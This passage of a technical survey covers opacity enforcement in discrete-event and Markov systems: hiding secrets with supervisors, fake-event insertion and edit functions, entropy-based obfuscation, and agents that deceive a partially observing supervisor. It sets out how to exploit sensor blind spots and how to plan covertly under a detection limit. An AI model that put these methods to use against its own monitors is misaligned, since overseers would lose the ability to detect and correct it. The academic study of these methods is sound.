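The hotel and the clinic are both in the park zone. The therapist is in the old town, which the taxi also crosses on its way to the park. The secret is that the taxi is at the clinic or the therapist's. A lone report of P would fit the hotel as well as the clinic, but M, O, P fits only the clinic, and a first report of O fits only the therapist. (The trips follow a pattern of events used by Ji and Lafortune (2017), in *Enforcing Opacity by Publicly Known Edit Functions*.)

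### Forbidding events

An event-disabling supervisor could block some of the legs. It bases its decisions on the events it can observe, here all the reports, and it can disable only the controllable ones. Suppose the taxi's software can block legs to the harbour, the market or the old town. It can't block the leg from the old town to the park, because that road is one-way with nowhere to stop, so P is uncontrollable.

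One can find the right decisions by treating the problem as a game on the observer's state estimates. The event-disabling supervisor chooses which events to permit, the system produces one of them, and the supervisor loses if the estimate ever contains only secret states. One then works backwards from the losing positions. The record M, O, P is losing, and the supervisor cannot prevent P after M, O, so M, O is losing too. The supervisor must therefore forbid O after M, and it must also forbid O at the depot. The hotel trip can still be completed, but a passenger for the clinic gets no further than the market and a passenger for the therapist never leaves the depot.

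An event-disabling supervisor can permit a secret run if it also permits a harmless run with the same record. Suppose two such supervisors both keep the secret, and a third permits exactly the runs that either of them permits. Each secret run still has its harmless counterpart, so the third keeps the secret too. Combining all the supervisors that keep the secret in this way gives the least restrictive one.

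The argument can fail if some controllable events are unobservable. After the same observations, the two event-disabling supervisors may permit different events, and those observations don't determine which supervisor the combined one should follow. *Optimal Synthesis of Opacity-Enforcing Supervisors for Qualitative and Quantitative Specifications* (2021) describes a system with two solutions that cannot be relaxed. One permits events $a$ and $c$ at the start and the other permits $b$ and $c$, so neither permits everything the other does.

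*Supervisory Control for Opacity* (Dubreil, Darondeau and Marchand, 2010) gives an algorithm for computing the most permissive controller that keeps a secret from one observer. Two earlier algorithms required either that the observer see every controllable event or that every event the observer sees be controllable. When there are several observers, each with a particular secret they must not learn, a most permissive controller always exists, but Badouel, Caillaud and Darondeau show that a finite automaton cannot always implement it.

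### When the observer knows what is forbidden

Forbidding a harmless run can expose a secret one. Suppose one unobserved turning leads to the hotel and another to the clinic, and the taxi reports P after either. If the event-disabling supervisor forbids the hotel turning, an observer who knows the policy and sees P is certain the taxi is at the clinic, while an observer who doesn't know the policy still thinks it may be at the hotel.

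A secret policy only has to avoid the records that were revealing in the original system. If the policy is public, each prohibition can remove runs that made other runs ambiguous to the observer, and the estimates must account for every earlier decision. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) treats an intermediate case, where the observer does not know the policy in advance but intercepts each decision as it is issued. Its algorithms find a solution whenever one exists, for any choice of observable and controllable events. If the observer also sees strictly more events than the event-disabling supervisor does, the problem is the same as with a public policy.

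With a public policy, choosing at random can succeed where every fixed policy fails. Xie, Yin and Li (2021), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control Using Nondeterministic Supervisors*, give an example that starts in a secret state. The only ways out are two unobservable events, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the event-disabling supervisor has four options:

- If it permits neither, the observer knows that the system is still in the secret state.
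- If it permits only $c_1$, there is a next report that reveals another secret state, because the observer knows that $c_2$ was impossible.
- If it permits only $c_2$, the same problem arises.
- If it permits both, both can happen, and a report that is possible only then reveals the secret.

A *nondeterministic* event-disabling supervisor instead tosses a coin to choose which of the two to permit. The observer knows that there was a toss but not how it came out, so each possible next report also has a harmless explanation. The odds of the coin don't affect opacity. Because the supervisor does know the result, Xie and colleagues have to track both the supervisor's estimate of the state and what the observer can infer about that estimate, which makes the computation harder.

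### Adding fictitious events

An *insertion function* changes the system's output but not its behaviour. Whenever the system produces an observable event, the function outputs zero or more fictitious events before the genuine one. Which events it inserts, if any, depends on what the system has produced so far, and the observer cannot tell fictitious events from genuine ones. In the taxi example, the fictitious events are fake queries. In Wu's design, the intermediary discards the answers to the fake queries, so the genuine queries get the same answers as before.

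An insertion function is *privately enforcing* if it keeps the secret from an observer who does not know about the function. To do this, it must have a response to everything the system can do, since it cannot block anything, and it must output only *safe* records, which the original system could have produced without revealing the secret at any point.

The taxi could send a fake H before its first report if that report is M, and a fake M if it is O. The clinic trip then gives H, M, O, P, exactly like the hotel trip, so its record is safe. The therapist trip gives M, O, which is also safe because it looks like the record of a taxi still on its way to the park.

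Finding such a function is also a game. *Enforcement of opacity by public and private insertion functions* (Ji, Wu and Lafortune, 2018) describes each position by two estimates, one fitting the altered record and the other the genuine record. The system moves by producing an event, and the function replies with an insertion. The procedure removes every position in which the function has no safe reply, then every move that leads to such a position, and repeats this until nothing changes. For example, sending M unaltered at the start of the clinic trip is ruled out, because no insertion can make the later P safe. Private enforcement is possible exactly when the starting position remains.

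The construction takes time of order $N^6$ for $N$ estimates, or about $10^{12}$ steps for 100 estimates. $N$ can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Surviving disclosure

Ji and colleagues mention two ways the server might eventually work out the insertion function. It could learn the pattern of altered records and compare it with the map, or it could guess what the designer was optimizing and run the same algorithm.

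If the server knows the function above, the record M, O reveals the therapist trip. A taxi that really drove to the market would have sent a fake H first, so only the therapist trip produces M, O.

A function that survives disclosure must be *publicly safe*. Every record it outputs must be one that it also outputs for some safe genuine record. If $L$ is the set of all genuine records, $L_{\text{safe}}$ the safe ones and $f$ the insertion function, the condition is

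$$f(L)\subseteq f(L_{\text{safe}}).$$

When a trip's first report is O, the taxi can meet this condition by sending H and M before it. Every trip then produces the sequence H, M, O, P or its beginning, and the function leaves the hotel trip unaltered. However much of the record the server has seen, it cannot rule out that the taxi is on its way to the hotel.

Ji and colleagues require both public and private safety, because the first does not imply the second. For example, an insertion function could make every taxi trip look like a visit to the clinic. A server operator who knew the function would learn nothing from the output, but one who did not would believe that every trip was to the clinic, and would be right whenever the taxi had gone there.

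They prove that if a privately enforcing function exists, so does one that meets both conditions. Their construction inserts nothing wherever the game allows that, and otherwise makes the longest insertion available. They exclude insertions that only loop, so a longest one exists. The resulting record never needs further alteration, since otherwise a longer insertion would have been possible earlier. A harmless run that produces this record without insertions is therefore left unaltered and provides the cover. For the taxi, this rule selects H, M over M alone.

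Wu assigns each fictitious event a cost and minimizes the worst-case total. If every suitable function may have to insert events forever, Wu instead minimizes the worst-case average cost per genuine event. The taxi's first function sends at most one fake query per trip. The second sends up to two, because protecting against disclosure requires one more on the way to the therapist.

Wu also applies insertion to a model of the University of Michigan's central campus. The requirement there is stricter than opacity, because the server must never be certain of the user's position, even when that position isn't secret. The UMDES Group, the Michigan research group that developed these methods, says on its web page *Communication-Obfuscation Project* that the model has only eight locations. A simplified version of the game still has 84 states.

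### Erasing and replacing events

Insertion cannot help if a genuine report reveals the secret by itself. Suppose the map server requires smaller zones and the clinic gets a zone of its own. No safe record contains a report from that zone, and an insertion function cannot remove such a report.

For each observable event, an *edit function* either outputs the event, with or without insertions before it, or erases it. Ji and Lafortune treat replacement as a combination of erasure and insertion, in which the function erases one event and inserts another when the next event occurs.

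With the original zones, the taxi could erase O when it comes first and P when it follows M, O. The server would then see nothing on the therapist trip and only M, O on the clinic trip. Each record also fits a taxi that has not yet reached a secret place, so the function works even if the server knows what the function erases. It would work the same way if the clinic had its own zone.

An edit function can always keep the secret by erasing everything, but that would make the map service useless. Ji and Lafortune therefore add constraints that forbid certain combinations of the true estimate and the observer's estimate. For example, a constraint might require the reported position to stay close to the true one. They remove the game positions that violate a constraint before looking for safe moves.

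With constraints, private enforcement no longer guarantees public enforcement. In Ji and Lafortune's example, the constraints leave only one privately enforcing function, corresponding to the taxi's first insertion function. Only the therapist trip produces M, O under that function, so no permitted function keeps the secret once the observer knows the function. To determine in general whether a permitted function can do so, Ji and Lafortune unfold the game into a tree that tracks both the genuine and altered records, because different histories can lead to the same position. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement*, by Mohajerani, Ji and Lafortune, reduces the computation for systems made of several interacting modules by simplifying each module first.

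The UMDES Group has also built an edit function into a tablet app that alters a walker's reported position in real time. The walker moves on a grid, and an indoor version used more than 30 by 40 cells. The reported position must never enter a secret cell or cross an obstacle, must stay within two cells of the true position, and may move at most three cells when the walker moves one. These conditions make the reported path believable, but they do not require that a harmless walk could produce the same path. They therefore do not by themselves protect the walker if the server has access to the edit function.

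The designer of an edit function may not know exactly what the observer sees. *Opacity Enforcement by Edit Functions Under Incomparable Observations* (Hadjicostis and Li, 2024) covers the case where the edit function and the observer each see some events that the other does not. The resulting game has imperfect information because the edit function must choose its edits without seeing every event the system produces.

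### What each method gives up

The table shows what the server receives from the taxi under each method, with the original zones.

| Trip | Genuine reports | Event-disabling supervisor | Insertion, fails if known | Insertion, survives disclosure | Edit function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | H, M, O, P | H, M, O, P | H, M, O, P | H, M, O, P | H, M, O, P |
| Clinic | M, O, P | M (the trip ends there) | H, M, O, P | H, M, O, P | M, O |
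| Therapist | O | nothing (no trip) | M, O | H, M, O | nothing |

The event-disabling supervisor keeps every report true, but it prevents passengers from reaching the clinic or the therapist. Disabling events may be acceptable for a machine that can do its job another way, but not for a taxi, whose job is to take passengers to their destinations.

Both insertion functions let every trip go ahead. After the fake queries are sent, the latest report is always true and only the reported route is false, so the map server can still give directions from the right zone. The edit function instead falsifies the taxi's current location. On the clinic trip, the server is never told that the taxi has reached the park, so it cannot give directions from there. In later work, the UMDES Group gives the intended recipient a second function that recovers the useful information from the altered output. This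 would not help the taxi, because the intended recipient of its reports is also the observer.

Insertion also causes delay, because each genuine query has to wait for the fake ones. The models record the order of events but not their timing. If a real server had data on how long the drive from the harbour to the old town takes, the taxi would have to space out its fake queries to match while the passenger waited for directions. A method by Falcone and Marchand uses delay as the protection, holding back events until the secret has expired. For example, the taxi could report P only after it had left the clinic. As Wu notes, this suits only secrets that matter for a limited time.

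As with any opaque system, the server may still be able to infer the secret with high probability. Suppose 10% of trips go to the hotel, 45% to the clinic and 45% to the therapist, and the server has these frequencies and the insertion function that still protects the secret when disclosed. The server receives H, M, O, P on every hotel and clinic trip, so the probability that a taxi reporting this sequence is at the clinic is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. *Ensuring Privacy in Location-Based Services* (2020) accounts for such frequencies by modelling the user's movements as an MDP.

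## Secrets in random systems: how confident an observer can become

A system can satisfy the yes-or-no definition of opacity even when the observer is 99% sure of the secret. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a secret run with probability 0.99 and a harmless run with probability 0.01 produce the same record. They argue that in random systems one should therefore measure how confident the observer can become.

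### The probability that a secret is proved

The measure closest to the yes-or-no definition is the probability that the observer becomes certain of the secret. In *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes*, Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder (2014) define this *probabilistic disclosure* as the total probability of the runs whose observations prove the secret. They take the highest disclosure over all *schedulers*, their name for the policies that choose actions, as if the scheduler were helping the observer.

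In the courier's original logs, two scans after the gate prove that she is at the clinic. Suppose the clinic phones on one morning in ten and she decides how often to scan there. The disclosure is 0 if she scans once and 0.1 if she scans twice, so the system's disclosure is the larger value, 0.1. In the example with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0 because no record proves the secret.

When the scheduler sees the true state, an algorithm can compute the disclosure. If a finite automaton can recognize the secret, another can recognize the runs that prove it. The algorithm combines this second automaton with the MDP and finds the policy most likely to produce such a run, which is a standard problem. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and exponential in the size of the secret's automaton. The same method determines whether the disclosure exceeds a threshold and whether it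 is exactly 0 or 1.

This definition assumes an observer who doesn't know the scheduler. It compares a secret run with every harmless run the MDP allows, including those the scheduler never produces. An observer who knew the scheduler could rule those out and might then be certain of the secret, even when the disclosure is 0.

### When the scheduler cannot see the state

If the scheduler cannot tell some states apart, no algorithm can compute the disclosure in every case, or even decide whether it exceeds a given threshold. To prove this, Bérard and colleagues start with any MDP whose controller has a goal and sees only part of the state. They make two identical copies and toss a coin to choose which one runs. Neither the scheduler nor the observer sees the toss, but the observer sees everything else.

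Every run in copy 2 is secret, but a run in copy 1 is secret only if it achieves the goal. An observer who sees a run achieve the goal therefore knows that it is secret, whichever copy produced it. If the run fails, it may have come from copy 1 and not be secret. The disclosure therefore equals the probability of achieving the goal. An algorithm that computes disclosure would also compute how likely a partly blind controller can be to achieve its goal, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do this in general.

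Some questions about certainty remain decidable. If a deterministic Büchi automaton describes the secret, one can decide whether some scheduler discloses it with probability 1. Such an automaton accepts an infinite run when the run keeps returning to certain states, and these automata can describe every secret that becomes recognizable after finitely many steps. If the scheduler has only finite memory, one can also decide this for all the other secrets that Bérard and colleagues consider, and decide whether the disclosure is 0. These problems are EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. They are easier than computing the disclosure because one only has to track the set of possible states, and there are finitely many such sets. The disclosure remains uncomputable even for schedulers with finite memory.

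### A ceiling on the observer's confidence

A designer could instead require that no record ever make the secret more than, say, 90% likely. The example with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 fails this requirement. Yin explains that checking the requirement is often undecidable even without a scheduler, because the check must track the observer's *belief*, the probability that it gives to each state. The subset construction examines at most $2^n$ sets, but beliefs can take infinitely many values. For example, if each further silent sensor reading multiplies the odds of the secret by 2/3, every reading produces a new belief. Approximate methods are faster but less precise.

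The secret can also be the system itself. Keroglou and Hadjicostis, as Shi and colleagues describe their work, study how to stop an observer from discovering which of several candidate models is the true one. In the pairwise case there are two candidates. If they are equally likely and give a record $y$ the probabilities $P_1(y)$ and $P_2(y)$, the observer's best guess is wrong with probability

$$\tfrac12\sum_y\min\{P_1(y),P_2(y)\}.$$

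Suppose the courier either heads for the bridge every morning or does so with probability 2/3, and the observer sees only which road she takes. Because the bridge is closed one morning in four, the observer sees her on it with probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, and otherwise sees her on the hill road. The observer's best guess is wrong 37.5% of the time after one morning, 12% after 20 mornings, and less than 1% after 100. Both policies can produce any sequence of roads, so the observer never becomes certain, but its confidence can get arbitrarily close to certainty. If the policies differed only on the first morning, the error would stay at 37.5% however long the observer watched.

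### Keeping an informed observer uncertain

Shi and colleagues measure the observer's remaining uncertainty with conditional entropy. Let $Z_T$ be 1 if the agent's last state is secret and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the whole sequence of observations. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\;H(Z_T\mid Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi\ge\zeta,$$

where $V^\pi$ is its expected total reward and $\zeta$ is the reward that it must earn. As before, the observer knows the dynamics and the policy. A record that makes the secret 99% likely leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so it counts as almost a complete leak.

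To hide its initial state, the agent maximizes $H(S_0\mid Y)$ instead. For a secret about the order of events, the 2025 version attaches an automaton that tracks the agent's progress through the secret task, and the agent hides the automaton's final state.

The measure counts an observer as fully informed whether they are sure that the secret occurred or sure that it didn't, so an agent that never enters a secret state scores 0. This makes the objective a poor fit for someone who wants to conceal a few visits to the clinic, because the agent can raise its score by going there more often. The problem doesn't arise when the secret is the initial state, because the agent cannot change $H(S_0)$.

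### Why the agent should remember

Stationary policies were enough to deceive a supervisor, but Shi and colleagues give a three-state example in which such policies are not enough to hide a secret. The agent starts at $q_0$, where it can stay or leave. If it leaves, it moves to $q_1$ or $q_2$ with equal probability and remains there. The secret is that it ends in $q_1$. At each step the agent spends in $q_1$ or $q_2$, a sensor identifies the state with probability 1/2 and is otherwise silent. There is no sensor at $q_0$, and the agent doesn't have to earn any reward.

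A single identification reveals the secret, so the observer remains uncertain only if the sensor never identifies the agent. If the agent leaves at once, the sensor gets two chances to identify it and fails both times with probability 1/4. The observer then considers the agent equally likely to be in either of the two states, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the conditional entropy is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits.

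Leaving later would give the sensor only one chance, but a stationary policy cannot reserve departure for the second move because its probability of staying, $\alpha$, must be the same at both moves. A larger $\alpha$ makes silence more common, but also makes the agent more likely never to leave, in which case the secret doesn't occur. The best compromise is $\alpha\approx0.55$. Silence then has probability 0.54 and leaves the observer 22% confident of the secret, and the conditional entropy is 0.41 bits.

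An agent that remembers whether it has already waited can stay at the first move and leave at the second. The sensor then always has exactly one chance and is silent half the time. After silence, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equally likely. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.5 bits, more than any stationary policy can achieve. A general way to search for such policies is to pair every state of the MDP with every state of a finite memory and look for a stationary policy in the enlarged MDP.

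### An objective without step costs

Standard planning methods add up a cost or reward for each step. In the three-state example, no fixed cost for staying at $q_0$ would represent how that move affects the secret. A silent reading protects the agent only to the extent that the policy makes both explanations of the silence likely, so the effect of one move depends on what the agent would have done in other runs. It also depends on later readings, since one of them may reveal the secret.

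Shi and colleagues therefore improve the policy by following the gradient of the conditional entropy. To the observer, the agent is a *hidden Markov model*, a system that moves between unseen states and emits a random signal from each. For every signal $o$ they define a matrix, an *observable operator*, with entries

$$A_o[i,j]=\Pr(\text{next state } i\mid\text{state } j)\;\Pr(\text{signal } o\mid\text{state } j).$$

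Multiplying the matrices in the order of the signals gives the probability of a record:

$$\Pr(o_0\dots o_T)=\mathbf 1^{\top}A_{o_T}\cdots A_{o_0}\,\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ lists the probabilities of the initial states and $\mathbf 1^{\top}$ adds up the entries of the result.

In the three-state example, let $\beta=1-\alpha$ and start from $\mu_0=(1,0,0)$. Applying the operator for silence twice gives

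$$(1,0,0)\to\left(\alpha,\tfrac\beta2,\tfrac\beta2\right)\to\left(\alpha^2,\;\tfrac{\alpha\beta}2+\tfrac\beta4,\;\tfrac{\alpha\beta}2+\tfrac\beta4\right).$$

Each entry is the probability of ending in that state with silence so far. Including the final reading halves the last two entries. The middle entry is then the probability of the secret and silence together, and the three entries add up to the total probability of silence. For $\alpha=0.55$, these two probabilities are 0.118 and 0.539, and dividing the first by the second gives the observer's 22% confidence in the secret.

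The policy affects these products only through the transition probabilities, so the product rule gives their derivatives: one replaces each matrix in turn by its derivative and adds the results. The gradient of the conditional entropy for policy parameters $\theta$ is then

$$\nabla_\theta H(Z_T\mid Y)=\sum_{y,z}\nabla_\theta P_\theta(z,y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P_\theta(z\mid y)}.$$

The sum covers every possible record. In one of the grid experiments, a record has 13 readings, each of which is either one of five sensor signals or silence, so there are up to 13 billion possible records. Shi and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a sample of records. The 2024 version computes the same probabilities with the forward–backward algorithm, which is standard for hidden Markov models, and identifies the heavy computation as the method's main drawback.

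To enforce the reward requirement, the *primal-dual* method puts a price $\lambda\ge0$ on missing reward and works with

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=H(Z_T\mid Y;\theta)+\lambda\,(V(\theta)-\zeta).$$

Each round moves the policy a small step towards higher $L$. It also raises the weight on the reward requirement if the reward is below $\zeta$ and lowers it if the reward is above. Shi and colleagues prove that the method converges, with probability 1, to a policy that meets the requirement and is a local maximum, though not necessarily a global one. The proof assumes a smooth family of policies and step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, with the weight changing more slowly than the policy. It also assumes that every local maximum of the reward meets the requirement, since otherwise the search could get stuck at a policy that earns too little.

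### Grids, sensors and a graph

In the grid experiments, a robot moves among 36 squares and sometimes slips sideways. Sensors cover parts of the grid and report the robot's presence with probability 0.9 in the 2024 version and 0.7 in the 2025 version. The 2025 version also has an experiment on a seven-state graph, where the secret is the robot's progress on a task with four possible stages.

| Experiment | Secret | Conditional entropy (bits) | Maximum (bits) | Reward earned (required) |
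|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 grid | whether the last state is secret | 0.930 | 1 | 0.328 (0.3) |
| 2024 grid | which of four corners it started from | 0.329 | 2 | 0.301 (0.3) |
| 2025 grid | whether the last state is secret | 0.888 | 1 | 0.313 (0.3) |
| 2025 grid | which of three squares it started from | 1.01 | 1.585 | 0.311 (0.3) |
| 2025 graph | which stage the task has reached | 1.115 | 2 | 0.207 (0.2) |

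(For the graph, Shi and colleagues give the maximum as 1.585 bits, the logarithm of 3, but four equally likely stages have an entropy of 2 bits.)

The robots hide their last state well by moving between sensor areas or avoiding the sensors, which keeps them from waiting at a goal square to collect reward. But part of their success comes from ending in secret states often. Since $H(Z_T) \ge H(Z_T\mid Y)$, a robot with $H(Z_T\mid Y) = 0.888$ bits must end in a secret state between 31% and 69% of the time.

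The starting point is harder to hide. In the 2024 grid, the observations reveal 1.67 of the 2 bits because the sensors are reliable and each corner tends to produce different readings. In the 2025 example, the robot starts outside every sensor's range but must pass through some of those ranges to reach a goal, and the observations reveal 0.58 bits.

Shi and colleagues found no other algorithm for this problem, so they compare theirs with a method that rewards the agent for acting randomly. On the 2024 grid, this baseline never reaches 0.4 bits for the last state, and with a large enough weight on randomness it fails the reward requirement. On the graph, an observer who guesses the most likely stage is wrong 38% of the time against the new method and about 20% against the baseline. The baseline ignores what the sensors detect, so these results show that random actions alone are a poor way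 to hide a secret. They don't show how close the new method comes to the global maximum. The grid policies also have no memory, and adding it might improve them further.

### From entropy to wrong guesses

Shi and colleagues justify maximizing conditional entropy with *Fano's inequality*, which relates it to the probability $P_E$ that the observer guesses the secret wrongly. They quote a simplified form:

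$$P_E\ge\frac{H(X\mid Y)-1}{\log_2(|\mathcal X|-1)},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible values of the secret $X$. A yes-or-no secret has two values, so the denominator is $\log_2 1=0$ and the bound is undefined. This is exactly the case of last-state opacity.

The full inequality does cover it:

$$H(X\mid Y)\le h(P_E)+P_E\log_2(|\mathcal X|-1),$$

where $h(p)$ is, as for the robot at the charging point, the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. With two values the last term vanishes, leaving $h(P_E)\ge H(X\mid Y)$. A conditional entropy of 0.888 bits then guarantees that the observer is wrong at least 31% of the time, and 0.930 bits raises this to 35%. For the graph, the full inequality guarantees an error of 22%, compared with 7% from the simplified form. The measured 38% is above both.

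The inequality gives only a lower bound, so a policy with higher conditional entropy can still be easier to guess against. This happens in the three-state example:

| Policy | Conditional entropy (bits) | Observer guesses wrongly | Observer proves the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.25 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Stay with probability 0.25 each time | 0.34 | 14.1% | 32.8% |
| Stay with probability 0.55 each time | 0.41 | 11.8% | 23.1% |
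| Wait once, then leave | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |

Among stationary policies, the one with the highest entropy gives the observer a lower error probability than the policy of leaving at once. It makes silence more common, but after silence the observer can guess "not secret" and usually be right. For a yes-or-no secret, the error probability also has an upper bound, $P_E\le H(X\mid Y)/2$. When $H(X\mid Y)$ is 0.41 bits, the lower and upper bounds allow any error probability between 8% and 20%.

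The policy with memory is the best of the four by entropy and by the observer's error. But both measures average over records, and in a quarter of the policy's runs the sensor in $q_1$ still identifies the agent and proves the secret.

### An observer who also sees the controls

*Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs* (Molloy and Nair, 2021) studies a related problem in which the entropy does become a sum. In a POMDP, or partially observed MDP, the agent (here called the controller) receives noisy measurements of the state and chooses each control based on the past measurements and controls. The goal is to hide the whole sequence of states from an observer who has the same record of measurements and controls. The *smoother entropy* is the uncertainty about this sequence once the record is complete.

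If $X_k$ is the state at time $k$, and $Y^k$ and $U^k$ are the measurements and controls up to then, the smoother entropy is

$$H(X_T\mid Y^T,U^{T-1})+\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}H(X_k\mid X_{k+1},Y^k,U^k).$$

This formula works backwards along the path, starting with the uncertainty about the final state and adding the uncertainty about each earlier state given the next one. Once the next state is known, later measurements contain no further information about the earlier one. Later controls add none either, because the controller chooses them from a record that the observer already has.

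Each term in the sum depends only on the current belief and the current control. The observer updates its belief from the dynamics, the control and the new measurement, without knowing the policy. One can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new MDP, with the terms of the sum as step costs, and solve it backwards from the final time. Random controls do not help here, because the observer sees every choice.

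Earlier methods often added up the observer's uncertainty about each state separately. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and never moves, and the observer learns nothing about which room. The observer's uncertainty is 1 bit at each of ten moments, for a total of 10 bits. But there are only two possible paths, so the smoother entropy is 1 bit. Molloy and Nair give a second formula that subtracts the dependence between consecutive states from this total, here 1 bit for each of the nine steps.

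Both formulas are useful because standard POMDP solvers require costs that are concave in the belief. The backward formula provides such costs when the goal is to help the observer, and the second formula provides them when the goal is to hide the path. The solvers can then approximate the best policy with a known limit on the error.

According to Shi and colleagues, their problem differs because their observer cannot see the actions. The agent's knowledge also matters. Their agent sees the true state, so if the observer could see its actions, each one would be a clue about that state. How much an action revealed would depend on the policy, so the observer could no longer update its belief without knowing the policy.

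The two methods also protect different things. The uncertainty about a whole path is at least as large as the uncertainty about any fact that the path determines, so a low smoother entropy means that an observer has little uncertainty about any such fact. But a high smoother entropy can still leave a particular fact exposed. For example, an observer could be very unsure of a patrolling robot's path but certain of its destination.

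## Observers who see only part of what the agent does

We have so far assumed that the supervisor who checks an agent against a reference policy sees every state on the agent's path. Real supervisors often see less, because some places have no sensor, two corridors may share one, and a camera can miss what passes in front of it. An observation function models these limits by turning the path into a record, and the supervisor has to judge the agent from that record alone.

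Write $\Gamma_O^{\pi}$ for the distribution of records under a policy $\pi$. By the data-processing inequality, the records of two policies cannot be easier to tell apart than their paths. The chain rule for KL divergence proves this and also gives the size of the loss. One can compute the divergence between two distributions over pairs of path and record in either order. Starting with the path gives the divergence between the paths and nothing more, because the sensors respond to a given path in the same way whichever policy produced it. Starting with the record gives the divergence between the records, plus the average divergence that remains between the paths once the record $y$ is known. The two totals must agree, so

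$$KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi^A}\|\Gamma^{\pi^S}\big)=KL\big(\Gamma_O^{\pi^A}\|\Gamma_O^{\pi^S}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi^A}(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,\Gamma^{\pi^S}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is never negative. It is the evidence the supervisor loses because different paths leave the same record.

### One camera for three routes

Suppose the courier can also take a ferry, and all three routes are always open. The company tells her to use the bridge on half of her mornings, the hill road on a quarter and the ferry on a quarter. Her errand again requires the hill road on half of her mornings, so she has to take the bridge or the ferry less often than she was told to. The table gives the divergence per morning, in nats, for three ways of doing this. A camera on one route shows only whether she used that route.

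| Trips she gives up | All routes watched | Bridge only | Hill only | Ferry only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of her bridge trips and a third of her ferry trips | 0.144 | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Half of her bridge trips | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0 |
| All of her ferry trips | 0.347 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.288 |

The bridge camera records both the hill road and the ferry as "not on the bridge". If she replaces every ferry trip with a hill trip, this observation still occurs on half of her mornings, and the divergence drops from 0.347 to 0. However long the company then watched the bridge, it could do no better than guess. If the company watched all three routes, this would be the worst of her three plans, so the agent's best policy depends on what the supervisor can see.

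With the hill camera, the courier's divergence is 0.144 in every row, which is also the lowest value she can achieve when the company watches everything. This follows from the coin-flip bound, which uses only whether the agent reached its target and so holds for any observer whose record reveals that. On the strict 2019 grid, the agent's divergence would be at least 2.51 nats with a reliable sensor on the red square alone, compared with 2.975 for a supervisor who sees all 400 squares. A supervisor who knows what the agent wants should therefore cover the target first and do so reliably, since the courier's divergence falls to 0.088 if the hill camera misses her three times in ten.

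### Why the agent's problem becomes hard

If the supervisor sees every state, the agent can find its best policy with a convex program. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2023) prove in *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception* that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard when the supervisor sees only part of what the agent does. They treat deception in this setting as a hypothesis-testing problem.

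The convex program no longer works because the divergence doesn't split into a penalty for each state. Many paths can produce the same record, so the probability of a record is a sum over paths, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't split into a separate term for each step.

As an approximation, Karabag and colleagues use *mixture policies*, in which the agent draws one policy from a list at the start and follows it to the end. The distribution of records and the probability of completing the task are then weighted averages of their values under the listed policies. Since both are linear in the weights and KL divergence is convex, choosing the weights is a convex problem. But the list can be enormous, since a grid of 400 squares with four moves each has $4^{400}$ deterministic stationary policies. Their algorithm converges to the optimal mixture, but convergence alone doesn't limit how long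 it takes.

When transitions and observations are both deterministic, they give a randomized algorithm that produces a path in polynomial time and achieves the optimal value. For KL divergence, this case also has a simple formula if the agent must succeed with certainty. Let $G$ be the set of records that some successful path can produce. Every record the agent leaves belongs to $G$, and its smallest possible divergence is

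$$-\ln \Pr\nolimits^{\pi^S}(G).$$

The agent achieves this minimum by producing the records in $G$ in the same relative proportions as an obedient agent does. If a quarter of an obedient agent's records could also have come from a successful path, the minimum is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. An extra sensor raises the minimum only if it distinguishes some obedient paths from all the successful paths that share their record, so more detail about paths whose records are already outside $G$ does not raise it.

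A supervisor can take little reassurance from the hardness result, because it concerns the worst case and an agent may not need the optimal policy to avoid detection.

### Limiting the chance of detection

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers*, reverse the roles of objective and constraint. Their agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping the probability of detection below a limit. The observer expects a normal user, who follows a known policy, and receives random signals from both states and actions. Under any stationary policy, these signals form a hidden Markov model, so the observer can compute the probability of a record. With $\pi^0$ for the normal user's policy and $V^{\pi}$ for the agent's expected reward, the problem is

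$$\max_{\pi}\;V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\big(\ln\Gamma_O^{\pi}(y)-\ln\Gamma_O^{\pi^0}(y)>\epsilon\big)\le\alpha .$$

The constraint limits how often the log-likelihood ratio passes a threshold $\epsilon$, not its average. As before, the observer knows the agent's policy.

Ma and colleagues derive the constraint from a sequential test, in which the observer updates the ratio after every signal and stops once it is high or low enough. But the constraint covers only the ratio at the end of the record. An observer who tracks the ratio throughout might accuse the agent at an earlier peak, so the limit $\alpha$ doesn't strictly apply to that observer.

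They also prove that memory can help. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each labelled heads or tails. The normal user is equally likely to choose either. The observer sees the moves but not the states, and raises the alarm after two heads. The agent starts in state 1, where heads keeps it in place and earns 1. Tails takes it to state 2, where heads returns it to state 1 only half the time, again for a reward of 1.

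Suppose two heads may occur at most 4% of the time. A memoryless policy must play heads with the same probability whenever it is in state 1, so this probability can be at most 0.2, and the agent earns 0.64 on average. An agent that remembers whether it has already moved can play heads first and then heads again with probability 0.04, which earns 1.04. This agent benefits because the alarm counts heads but ignores their order. An observer that kept track of the order could notice that the first move is always heads, which would improve detection here without a new sensor.

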